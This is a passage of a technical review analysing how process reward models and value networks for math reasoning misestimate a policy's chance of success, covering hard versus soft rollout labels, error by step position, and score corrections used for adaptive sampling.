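| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The usual hard label is never below p on average, so it can cause overconfidence but not underconfidence. The bias peaks at 0.65, when p is about 0.26, and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A rule requiring at least four successes would make scores too low on hard problems and too high on easy ones, the reverse of the usual summary. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and recommend the lowest, because performance fell as the rule got stricter. But they measured answer selection and error detection, neither of which depends on whether a score matches a success rate.

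We can estimate the bias on real problems from figures published for another purpose. In eight attempts, the policy Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves 98.1 percent of problems at least once in GSM8K, 92.0 percent in MATH and 59.6 percent in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad questions. These percentages are the average hard labels it would produce at the start of a solution. A majority vote over eight attempts is right on 96.7, 87.1 and 44.4 percent of the problems, respectively. Since a majority vote is usually at least as accurate as a single attempt, hard labels would overstate the success rate by at least about 1, 5 and 15 percentage points.

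The bias grows with difficulty here, but a low success rate alone isn't enough to produce it. On College Math, the majority vote is right only 47.8 percent of the time, yet the gap is just 5 points. The policy probably solves most of these problems either nearly always or nearly never, and hard labels are accurate in both cases.

### Soft labels are noisy but unbiased

When p is 0.1, the soft label from eight rollouts is 0 about 43 percent of the time, 1/8 about 38 percent of the time, and higher otherwise, but it still averages 0.1. Predicting the average label minimizes both cross-entropy and squared error, so this noise slows learning but doesn't change the value the model is trained to predict.

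*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a process reward model on soft labels from about 200,000 solutions. It argues that labels near 0.5 contribute weaker gradients and so change the model less. This is true only when the model's score is also near 0.5. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's output before the sigmoid is the score minus the label, so a label of 0.5 gives a large gradient of 0.4 when the score is 0.9. Labels near 0.5 are therefore the ones that would correct an overconfident model.

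A model can also learn to predict how reliable its score is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* keeps the usual score, μ, and adds a second output, κ. The two define a beta distribution over the success rate, with parameters μκ and (1 − μ)κ. With μ = 0.5 and κ = 2, every success rate is equally likely. With μ = 0.5 and κ = 20, the success rate probably lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is 0.5 in both cases, so a low κ marks the score as unreliable without correcting it.

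### Which reward models does the hard-label bias affect?

| Reward model | Step labels |
|---|---|
| ReasonEval | Human marks |
| Math-Shepherd | At least 1 of 8 rollouts |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | At least 1 of 8 rollouts, filtered by a judge |
| Qiao and colleagues' standard model | Share of successful rollouts |

Hard labels can't be the whole cause of overestimation, because Qiao and colleagues found it in a model trained on soft labels. Hard labels are a plausible cause of Math-Shepherd's overestimation. The filter used for the Qwen model changes the calculation and probably makes it a worse estimator of success.

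Suppose the judge is always right, and consider a correct step from which 10 percent of rollouts succeed. In 57 percent of cases the hard label is 1, the judge agrees, and the step can stay in the training data. In the other 43 percent the label is 0, the judge disagrees, and the filter removes the solution. The model could have learned from these removed examples that a correct step may have a low chance of success. Every remaining copy of the step has the label 1, so the model learns a score of 1.0 instead of 0.57.

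The filter has the opposite effect on wrong steps. If a rollout recovers from a wrong step, the step is labeled 1, the judge disagrees, and the filter removes the solution. The remaining wrong steps are all labeled 0, even where recovery is fairly common. A policy that often corrects itself would then get scores that are too low after a mistake. This might explain why Park and colleagues' figures show the most underestimation for the two R1 policies on MATH500, since such models often correct their own work. But this explanation is a guess, and the underestimation itself may not be real, because it nearly disappears in Ma and colleagues' rescoring.

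Zhang and colleagues also drop every step after the first one labeled 0, reasoning that the validity of later steps no longer matters. That makes sense for a model used to find the first error, but Park and colleagues scored prefixes after every step. Most solutions fail on AIME, so many of those prefixes must contain an earlier mistake, and the Qwen model had little or no training on such text.

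### Right answers from wrong steps

A hard label marks a wrong step as correct when a rollout recovers from it, and marks a correct step as wrong when a weak completer never reaches the right answer from it. *SCAN* (2025) attributes these errors mainly to the completer's limits.

Extra rollouts mean that fewer correct steps are labeled wrong, but more wrong steps are labeled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the hard label as the maximum over all rollouts, so another rollout can raise the label but never lower it. For example, if a completer succeeds 10 percent of the time after a certain correct step and 5 percent of the time after a certain wrong one, extra rollouts make both steps more likely to be labeled correct.

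| Rollouts | Correct step labeled 0 | Wrong step labeled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 19% |
| 8 | 43% | 34% |
| 16 | 19% | 56% |

Wang, Li and colleagues saw this trade-off when they compared hard labels with their own manual marks on 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86 percent accurate at four rollouts and less accurate beyond that, which they attributed to wrong steps labeled 1. Soft labels moved closer to the manual marks as rollouts increased. The 86 percent may not hold for harder problems, because a strong completer rarely fails after a correct step on grade-school problems, so there are few correct steps labeled 0 for extra rollouts to fix.

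They also found that a completer makes much better labels if it has already trained on the questions. This helps with judging steps, but it may distort estimates of success, because a model is likely to succeed more often on questions it has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their completers on MetaMath, an expanded version of the GSM8K training problems, and then labeled solutions to GSM8K training problems. Their labels, both soft and hard, may therefore be too optimistic about new problems.

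*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that steps with a positive label but very few successful rollouts behave like mislabeled negatives and harm training. To analyze such noise, it assumes that each label flips with the same probability η, below one half. If the true chance of a positive label is q, the average label becomes

q + η(1 − 2q).

If labels flip at random with probability η = 0.1, a q of 0.1 becomes 0.18 and a q of 0.9 becomes 0.82, so random flips alone produce the usual hard-easy pattern. The paper acknowledges that real noise varies from step to step, and the flips in hard labels are certainly more common in one direction than the other.

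If the score is supposed to give the chance of success, most of this isn't noise, because a wrong step from which the policy often recovers should get a fairly high label.

### Better error detection, unknown calibration

Zhang and colleagues compared label types by training four reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter base. Best-of-8 is the average accuracy over seven benchmarks when the reward model picks one of eight solutions. F1 is the average score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The last two columns use Omni-MATH, the hardest set in ProcessBench.

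| Labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | F1 | First errors found | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Rollouts (own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Language model judge (own data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human marks (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The model trained on human labels detected errors best, even though its dataset, PRM800K, was the smallest and contains only MATH problems. The type of label made little difference to answer selection, where all four models did slightly worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2.

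Only the two models trained on Zhang and colleagues' data were trained on the same solutions with different labels. The one with rollout labels wrongly flagged 46 percent of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 9 percent on GSM8K. The one with judge labels wrongly flagged 5 percent and 1 percent. These false flags count heavily against the rollout model on ProcessBench. But if a correct step on a very hard problem is unlikely to lead to a correct answer, a model that predicts success should give it a low score. The rollout model may therefore be better calibrated for success, despite its lower F1. Zhang and colleagues don't report calibration, so this remains untested.

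The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data also learned from hard labels, but it passed 95 percent of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and found almost none of the errors. The two datasets differ in their problems, solutions and completers, and some of these differences evidently matter as much as the labelling rule.

ProcessBench also includes solutions that contain a mistake but end with the right answer. The same base model located the mistake in 3.8 percent of these after training on Math-Shepherd's data and in 38.2 percent after training on PRM800K. The released Qwen model, built on the same base, located it in 53.9 percent. Because the final answer is right, a low score on such a solution underestimates the chance of success. Zhang and colleagues marked solutions by hand and found that, among those with right answers, such mistakes were more common on harder problems. A good error detector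 can therefore be expected to make some large underestimates on hard problems, where the usual summary implies only overestimates.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of hard and soft labels also measured selection and error detection. The two kinds of label did about equally well with 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels did substantially better after filtering cut the data to 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues explain that a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes right and wrong steps harder to tell apart. A model that estimates the chance of success needs those lower values, so their advice to use hard labels shouldn't carry over to calibration. The comparison also may not isolate the effect of the labels, since the training setup they describe uses cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft labels.

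A limited search found no study that reports signed errors for reward models that differ only in whether they were trained on hard or soft labels. Researchers could run such a study with Qiao and colleagues' training collection, because they could derive both kinds of label from its rollout counts.

### ReasonEval, Math-Shepherd and Qwen

Park and colleagues describe ReasonEval as already fairly well calibrated but poor at choosing answers, and the Qwen model as poorly calibrated but good at choosing them. The table shows how much they differ, including the accuracy of the policy R1-Qwen-7B when each reward model picks the best of 64 solutions. A single attempt by that policy succeeds on 76 percent of MATH500 problems and 14 percent of AIME problems. The minimum average scores are calculated from the number of solutions the previous section's sampling rule gives for each model's uncorrected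 scores.

| | ReasonEval | Math-Shepherd | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions requested, MATH500 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 1.04 |
| Solutions requested, AIME | 9.7 | 7.7 | 1.25 |
| Minimum average score before step 1, MATH500 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Minimum average score before step 1, AIME | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Best-of-64 accuracy, MATH500 | 63% | 85% | 86% |
| Best-of-64 accuracy, AIME | 0% | 30% | 27% |

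ReasonEval's choices are worse than picking a solution at random for this policy. On MATH500, it beats a single attempt for only three of the six policies. It also overestimates the chance of success on AIME, where its average score before the first step is at least 0.37 but no policy solves more than 14 percent of the problems. ReasonEval is "fairly well calibrated" only compared with models that do worse.

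ReasonEval's smaller error is weak evidence that training on human marks helps. Human marks record whether a step is correct, so a model that learned them perfectly would score every correct start on AIME as 1 and badly overestimate the chance of success. ReasonEval may come closer to the success rate because it classifies steps less confidently, and so gives more middling scores. The three models also differ in their base models, their training problems and the policies that wrote their training solutions, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

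Xia and colleagues make a closer comparison between two models built on Mistral-7B, one trained on PRM800K's human labels and the other on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. On MATH solutions that all end in the right answer, the model trained on human labels is better at identifying those that contain a mistake, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. On GSM8K solutions, the model trained on rollout labels does better, with 0.94 against 0.80. PRM800K has no GSM8K problems, while Math-Shepherd's data has many. This suggests that training on problems similar to the test problems can matter more than having better labels, at least for ranking.

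### The problem mix sets the fallback score

Uncertain scores shrink toward the average label, which depends on the mix of problems and the labelling rule. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a model trained on soft labels scores unfamiliar problems at 0.5. With hard labels from eight rollouts, the average label is 0.86, so the model scores those problems at 0.86.

| Problems | Average error, soft labels | Average error, hard labels |
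|---|---|---|
| Hard | +0.20 | +0.61 |
| Medium | 0 | +0.43 |
| Easy | −0.20 | +0.03 |

Hard labels remove the underconfidence on easy problems and triple the overconfidence on hard ones. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern, with large overestimates on AIME and little underestimation anywhere. A training set with more easy problems would raise the fallback score under either rule.

There is little evidence from real training runs. Qiao and colleagues left a geometry set out of training but did not vary the difficulty of the training problems. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* varied it but measured only how well the verifier selected answers.

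*Calibrated Decision Rewards* runs a smaller test that keeps the judge fixed and changes only the data used to fit a two-parameter correction to its scores. Fitting the correction to MATH answers lowered the FuturixAI judge's ECE in all four other subjects tested but raised the softmax judge's ECE in all four, so a correction learned on one kind of problem can worsen calibration on another. On code, fitting the correction to 100 labeled programs lowered the FuturixAI judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090, with an improvement in 19 of 20 random splits of the data. This kind of correction can't reorder the scores, so it didn't make the judge any better at telling working programs from broken ones.

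## How does the error change from the first step to the last?

A reward model that never misjudges a step can still badly overestimate the chance of success early in a solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the policy has a 10 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each one. Its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, before the first step and 0.90 after nine correct steps. The label for "correct so far" is 1 as long as no step has been wrong, so a model that learned these labels perfectly would overestimate the chance of success by 0.65 at the start, 0.41 after five correct steps and 0.10 after nine.

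The error at the start of a solution grows with the difficulty of each step and the number of steps. For a ten-step solution, it is 0.10 if the risk of a mistake at each step is 1 percent, and 0.97 if the risk is 30 percent. For a 20-step solution with a 10 percent risk per step, the chance of success at the start is 0.12, so the error is 0.88. Hard labels from eight rollouts give almost as large an error as step labels. With ten steps and a 10 percent risk, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the eight rollouts from the start succeeds. Training on the share of successful rollouts avoids this source of overestimation, because the model learns a starting value of 0.35, which is the true chance of success.

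In real solutions, the risk is spread less evenly. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that most steps in solutions to MATH problems barely change the policy's chance of success. If one step accounted for the whole 65 percent risk, the error would stay at 0.65 until that step and then disappear.

### Scores for a bare question

Park and colleagues apply a sampling rule to bare questions, which gives evidence about the error before the first step. The rule requires (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that N independent attempts with success probability p all fail, to be at most 1 percent, so one sample is enough only if the score is at least 0.99. With the Qwen reward model, the rule used an average of 1.04 samples per question on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME, so the model must have given a score of 0.99 or higher to at least 480 of the 500 MATH500 questions and 45 of the 60 AIME questions.

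For comparison, Llama-3.2-1B would need 18 samples at its average MATH500 success rate of 23 percent and about 1,150 at its average AIME success rate of 0.4 percent.

The next table compares the error on bare questions with the average error once the policy has started writing. The figures for bare questions are minimums calculated from the sample counts. The figures for later prefixes are expected calibration errors (ECE), which are maximums because the average signed error can't be larger than the ECE.

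| Policy | MATH500: bare question | Later prefixes | AIME: bare question | Later prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | at least 0.75 | at most 0.28 | at least 0.95 | at most 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

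For every policy on both benchmarks, the overestimation is larger before the first step than on average afterwards. This fits the ten-step example, but the size of the drop is uncertain. In Ma and colleagues' rescoring, the ECE for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME is 0.77, not far below 0.82. The model may also not have been trained to score a question without any steps, because process reward models learn from labels attached to steps. A score near 1 may mean only that the text contains no mistake yet.

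Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval gave bare questions lower scores, but these were still far too high on AIME. On MATH500, their sample counts don't show whether the scores were too high. Math-Shepherd's count is compatible with any average score from 0.57 to about 0.94, a range that includes the policies' average solve rate of 60 percent.

### Value networks become less accurate

Reinforcement learning research has measured more closely how the error changes along a solution. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models, trains a value network, or critic, alongside the policy. If the reward is a pass/fail label with no discount for delay, the network is trained to estimate the policy's chance of success from the first token onward, unlike a process reward model trained on step labels.

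Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a value network on DeepSeekMath 7B's solutions to MATH problems and found that its mean absolute error rose as the solutions progressed. They measured the success rate from each step with 256 rollouts, which kept the standard error at or below about 0.03. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Yet it had seemed well trained, because its explained variance, a common measure of fit, was between 0.7 and 0.9.

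One proposed explanation for the rise in error is that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. This may be right, but the error could also rise because the true success rate moves away from its starting value.

A value network that gives a score of 0.35 at every point of the ten-step solution would be exactly right at the start. After five steps, 59 percent of solutions are still correct and have a 0.59 chance of success, while the rest have none. The mean absolute error is then 0.29, and it rises to 0.43 after nine steps. The average signed error is zero at every step because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. A network whose score reflects only the problem's difficulty will therefore become less accurate without becoming overconfident. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value network often scored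 hopeless prefixes as good and promising ones as bad, but they don't report how the average signed error changes with position.

### Recognizing the problem before the attempt

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) provides evidence that a value network can distinguish hard problems from easy ones long before it can distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The network scored the beginning of eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and the paper compared these scores with the final results. Within-problem AUC is the chance that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong solution to the same problem. The table gives it only for solutions that have not yet reached an answer.

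| Tokens read | Score variance between problems | Within-problem AUC | Problems compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 99.6% | 0.52 | 46 |
| 1,024 | 98.2% | 0.60 | 46 |
| 2,048 | 95.5% | 0.65 | 46 |
| 3,072 | 92.4% | 0.70 | 41 |
| 4,096 | 90.5% | 0.84 | 30 |

After 256 tokens, the value network's scores hardly distinguish attempts at the same problem, but their AUC across all the solutions is already 0.96. The question and the start of a solution evidently contain a lot of information about difficulty. It is therefore less likely that the Qwen reward model gave most AIME questions near-perfect scores because it had too little information to judge their difficulty. However, AUC measures only ranking, so the value network's scores could still have been too high or too low overall.

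The lack of early separation between attempts is partly what an ideal estimator would show too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO* (a separate team from the one behind *Math-Shepherd*), use Bayes' theorem to show how much each new token should change the estimate. If V is the chance of success before the token and V′ is the chance after it, then

log(V′ / (1 − V′)) − log(V / (1 − V)) = log[P(token | success) / P(token | failure)].

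The same rule applies to whole steps. In the ten-step example, every successful solution has a correct first step, but so do 85 percent of the failures. A correct first step therefore multiplies the odds of success by only 1 / 0.85, or 1.18, and raises the probability from 0.35 to 0.39. A fatal mistake never appears in a successful solution, so it reduces the probability to zero.

Wang and colleagues tested whether value networks can at least predict if the chance of success rises or falls during a solution. They took 64 training problems with eight solutions each and ran 128 continuations from each of nine points, 10 to 90 percent of the way through every solution. PPO's value network did no better than guessing, predicting the direction of change between neighboring points correctly 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last.

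Many of those changes were small enough to be rollout noise. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, a standard value network was right only 51.2 percent of the time even on changes larger than one standard error. Wang and colleagues' network, which forms its estimate by summing a change in log-odds at each token, reached 53.9 percent. The improvement is small, and on AIME solutions their network's absolute error still grows toward the end.

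Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, gave a value network a worked solution along with the policy's attempt. This reduced the network's squared error more toward the end of the attempt than at the beginning. One likely explanation is that there is little to compare with the worked solution at first, but later the comparison can expose mistakes that an ordinary value network misses.

### When early scores are too low

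A model trained only on finished solutions can underestimate the chance of success at the start. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) examines the common practice of starting PPO's value network from a reward model that learned to score only the last token of an answer. The network gave lower values to earlier tokens. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the reward model never having learned to score unfinished text.

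They didn't compare the values with rollouts, but a steady rise is still a sign of bias. If finished solutions stay in the count with their final result, the policy's average chance of success is the same at every position, even though an individual solution's chance can rise or fall. In the ten-step example, after five steps 59 percent of the solutions have a 0.59 chance of success and the rest have none, so the average is still 0.35.

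This bias made early tokens look better than they were, because the value kept rising after them. The policy learned to write shorter solutions, and its accuracy fell. A second problem was that PPO's usual settings shrink the influence of the final reward by 5 percent per token, so a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6 percent of the reward. Yuan and colleagues trained the value network in advance on solutions from a fixed policy and removed the shrinkage from its training targets. The two changes raised PPO's score on AIME from 5.6 to 49.0, and *VAPO* (2025) later adopted both.

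Whether a reward model scores early steps too high or too low depends on how training treats unfinished solutions. Step labels push early scores up, while a model that has seen labels only at the end may score the same text too low. Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier should avoid the second problem, because they trained it to predict after every token whether the final answer would be correct.

### After the first mistake

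In the ten-step example, a mistake always leads to a wrong answer, but policies sometimes recover. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* defines a prefix as erroneous once it contains a mistake, so a perfect detector would keep the score at 0 even when the policy still has a fair chance of reaching the right answer.

The next table keeps the 10 percent risk per step and gives the average signed error over all solutions. The hypothetical reward model scores a solution 0 once it detects a mistake and 1 otherwise. In the last two columns, the policy recovers from 20 percent of its mistakes, which raises its overall success rate from 0.35 to 0.48.

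| Steps written | Detects every mistake, no recovery | Detects every mistake, 20% recovery | Misses half of mistakes, 20% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.65 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| 3 | +0.38 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| 5 | +0.24 | +0.11 | +0.32 |
| 7 | +0.13 | 0.00 | +0.26 |
| 9 | +0.04 | −0.09 | +0.21 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.13 | +0.20 |

With recovery, a perfect detector starts overconfident and ends underconfident, while one that misses half the mistakes stays overconfident throughout. On hard problems, the Qwen reward model is probably closer to the last column, because it correctly located the first error in only 55 percent of wrong Omni-MATH solutions in the ProcessBench results, and its average error on AIME is positive.

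Published examples differ on whether a reward model's scores fall after a mistake. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compares reward models on two solutions from Math-Shepherd's validation data. PQM, a process reward model trained to rank steps, could keep giving high scores after a fatal error, while the scores from the paper's own model dropped immediately and stayed low. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a similar drop on a GSM8K solution, with the penalty continuing over later tokens. Both papers use these examples to illustrate their own methods, and neither gives the policy's success rate after the mistake, so the low scores could be accurate or much too low.

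*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in preliminary experiments that PPO's value didn't fall at the step containing the underlying error. The paper attributes this to the value network predicting the final result rather than the correctness of the current step. That can be only part of the explanation, because the network can also misjudge the chance of success. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a solution correctly notes that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then wrongly claims that x = 0 is the only solution. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992 between the two statements, but the value network predicted a rise of 0.036.

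### Position, length and difficulty

Averaging errors by step number can create a trend that no individual solution has. For example, a test set might contain equal numbers of easy problems with five-step solutions and hard problems with 20-step solutions. If the score is too high by a constant 0.1 throughout each easy solution and a constant 0.5 throughout each hard one, the average error is 0.3 for the first five steps, then jumps to 0.5 because only the hard problems have a sixth step.

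Pooling all the prefixes causes a related distortion by giving long solutions more weight. In the same example, long solutions supply four-fifths of the prefixes, so the average error is 0.42 if every prefix counts equally but 0.30 if every solution does. The pooled errors that Park and colleagues report may have this distortion.

A solution's length can also be mistaken for evidence about the quality of its reasoning. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards solutions when the policy assigns low probabilities to its own words. On the solutions studied, much of what the method detected was length, and shorter solutions from reasoning models tend to be correct more often. The finding concerns a policy's confidence, but a reward model could learn the same shortcut and lower its score as a solution gets longer, whether or not the solution contains a mistake.

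Kazemnejad et al. and Wang et al. measure position as a fraction of the finished solution. Short and long solutions then both contribute to the whole curve, so the mix of problems stays about the same. But that fraction is unknown while the policy is still writing, so an error measured at the 90 percent point can't be used directly to correct a live score. The table from *Unlocking the Critic* uses absolute length, which is known during writing, but the number of problems it compares falls from 46 to 30 as solutions finish.

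A limited search found no study that reports a process reward model's calibration error by step. Park and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Qiao and colleagues measured success rates at many different points, but all pool the steps. A researcher could estimate the average signed error at step k without new rollouts by taking all the solutions that reach that step and subtracting the share that eventually succeed from the average score after it. This works because each solution's own ending serves as one rollout from its prefix.

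To separate the effect of a step's position from that of the problem's difficulty, the comparison would have to use the same problems at every step and weight them equally. It shouldn't sort solutions by their final length, because length is related to whether they succeed. Absolute errors would need more care, because rollout noise also changes along a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that estimates from a few rollouts become more accurate in later steps, as the policy's result becomes more predictable. With only eight rollouts per prefix, an apparent fall in absolute error could come partly from more accurate measurements rather than from the reward model.

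## What do the errors cost, and which corrections work?

Errors in a reward model's scores do no harm if they leave every decision unchanged. Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect best-of-N or beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and drops the lowest-scoring ones. Park and colleagues rank solutions with the original scores even when they use corrected scores to decide how many to sample.

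Systems that rank solutions by their average step score, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* does, are an exception. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.6 and 0.6, and another has 0.95 and 0.2. The first has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.58. Squaring every score keeps the individual scores in the same order but changes the averages to 0.36 and 0.47, so the second solution now ranks higher.

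### Sharing samples among problems

Errors do harm when a system compares scores across problems. Park and colleagues' adaptive sampling rule uses a problem's score to choose how many attempts to draw, aiming for a 99 percent chance of at least one success. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5 needs 7 attempts. If the score overestimates that rate at 0.9, the rule draws only 2 attempts, which reduces accuracy because the chance of at least one success falls to 75 percent. If the score underestimates it at 0.2, the rule draws 21 attempts and wastes computing time on the extra 14.

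The table shows what happened when Park and colleagues applied this rule with the Qwen reward model and a limit of 64 attempts.

| Policy and problems | One attempt | Best of 64 | Adaptive, raw scores | Adaptive, corrected scores | Samples used after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
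| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

The raw scores are so close to 1 that the rule almost always stops after one attempt. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, stopping so early loses nearly all of the 25 points that best-of-64 gains. With corrected scores, the rule recovers most of those points using 64 percent of the samples.

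But much of that recovery must come from drawing about 41 attempts per problem instead of one. Park and colleagues' table doesn't include a comparison with a fixed 41 attempts on every problem, so it doesn't show that moving samples from easy problems to hard ones helps.

Correction can also waste attempts when the raw scores are less extreme. With Math-Shepherd's raw scores, Qwen-2.5-7B makes about 5.5 attempts per MATH500 problem and gets 84.4 percent of the problems right. With corrected scores, it makes more attempts and gets 83.5 percent right.

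On AIME, the corrected scores save few samples because the rule gives the hardest problems the most attempts. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. R1-Qwen-7B appears to lose almost 9 points after correction, although it uses 96 percent of the samples. Its best-of-64 figure corresponds to solving 16 of the 60 problems and seems to come from a single selection, while the adaptive figure averages 100 trials. Luck could explain much of the difference, as well as Qwen-2.5-7B's apparent gain.

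Park and colleagues also tried adaptive beam search. On AIME with R1-Qwen-7B, one version solved 31.7 percent of the problems, compared with 13.3 percent for ordinary beam search, and used less than half as many generations. They ran each search only once and didn't try the adaptive version with raw scores, so the results don't show whether calibration caused the gain.

Adaptive sampling can still work when scores are overconfident. In Qiao and colleagues' tests on visual problems, the standard reward model, which is also overconfident, averaged 54.9 percent with adaptive sampling, 55.0 percent with a fixed 16 attempts, and 51.8 percent with a single attempt. Its scores evidently allowed enough extra attempts. The comparison doesn't give sample counts, so it is unclear whether the adaptive rule reduced the number of attempts.

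### Abstaining and stopping early

A system could also use the scores to decline problems it will probably get wrong. Park and colleagues suggest this use but don't test it. With raw scores, it would be nearly useless on AIME. Llama-3.2-1B solves almost no AIME problems, but the Qwen reward model scores 45 of them at 0.99 or higher, so a rule that declines anything below 0.5 would still let Llama attempt at least those 45.

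The corrected scores would work much better. The sampling rule gave this policy the full 64 attempts on essentially every AIME question, which happens only when the rule's cautious estimate of success is below about 0.07. A cutoff of 0.1 would therefore decline essentially all of them. It could also decline problems that the policy would have solved, depending on how far the corrected scores underestimate success.

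*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* uses its scores to stop sampling early. For each step, its reward model, BetaPRM, combines the score μ and the reliability output κ into an uncertainty:

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

The system averages μ over a solution's steps, with a penalty for uncertainty. It stops when the pessimistic estimate for the leading solution is higher than the optimistic estimate for every other solution. Otherwise, it truncates a strong alternative at a weak or uncertain step and samples new continuations from there. This used up to 34 percent fewer tokens than fixed best-of-16 and improved accuracy.

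Adding the same amount to every solution's average score would not by itself change when this rule stops, but σ shrinks as μ approaches 1. With κ = 20, σ is 0.109 at a score of 0.5 and 0.048 at 0.95. Inflated scores can therefore look more certain than they should and cause the rule to stop the search too soon, although scores bunched near 1 also leave smaller gaps between solutions.

### Scores as training rewards

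*Calibrated Decision Rewards* trains the policy on each answer's reward minus the average reward of the eight answers to the same problem. If the judge overestimates all eight rewards by 0.11, the error cancels. The strength of the training signal depends on the gap between rewards for right and wrong answers.

The judge's slight underconfidence on the full set did no visible harm. Training on its scores raised MATH500 accuracy from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, and training on the answer key raised it to 76.9 percent. Random rewards added only 0.65 points.

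Training on the hard problems alone reached 74.1 percent accuracy with the judge and 75.3 percent with the answer key, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The judge's weaker separation of right and wrong answers explains the shortfall better than its overconfidence on those problems, which Agnihotri and Kapoor blame, because a uniform overestimate would cancel out. The judge's average rewards for right and wrong answers were only 0.32 apart, while the answer key's are always 1 apart. The judge's partial credit was useful when all eight answers failed, because the answer key then gives no signal. Adding that credit to the answer key raised accuracy to 75.7 percent.

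### One curve for every score

The simplest corrections change each score without looking at the problem again. Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T:

new score = σ(logit(old score) / T).

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Researchers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest error on problems with measured success rates. With T = 3, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73. But no temperature can move a score above 0.5 to below 0.5. A raw score of 0.99 on an AIME question will stay above 0.5, even though none of Park and colleagues' policies solves more than 14 percent of AIME questions.

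Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose four equal-sized groups of prefixes, ordered from lowest to highest score, succeed 20, 50, 30 and 80 percent of the time. The middle two are out of order, so the method pools them and gives both 40 percent.

Histogram binning divides the range of scores into equal bins and replaces each score with the success rate measured in its bin. If prefixes with scores between 0.9 and 1 succeed 70 percent of the time, all of those scores become 0.7. Both methods can move scores across 0.5, but they create ties, and histogram binning can also reverse the order of scores.

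Park and colleagues found that these methods often helped with weak policies such as Llama-3.2-1B but usually failed on AIME. The methods work only when prefixes with the same score have about the same success rate, whatever problem they come from. Park and colleagues say that scores must be consistently too high or consistently too low, but that is too strict for isotonic regression and histogram binning, which can lower high scores and raise low ones.

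A rough calculation shows why Llama-3.2-1B is easier to correct. It treats the expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH500 as the average overestimate and subtracts it from every score. For Llama-3.2-1B, subtracting 0.28 changes an AIME error from +0.24 to −0.04. For R1-Qwen-7B, subtracting 0.11 only reduces the error from +0.51 to +0.40. The error for R1-Qwen-7B depends much more on the problem, so the correction has to use the text as well as the score.

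### Quantile regression

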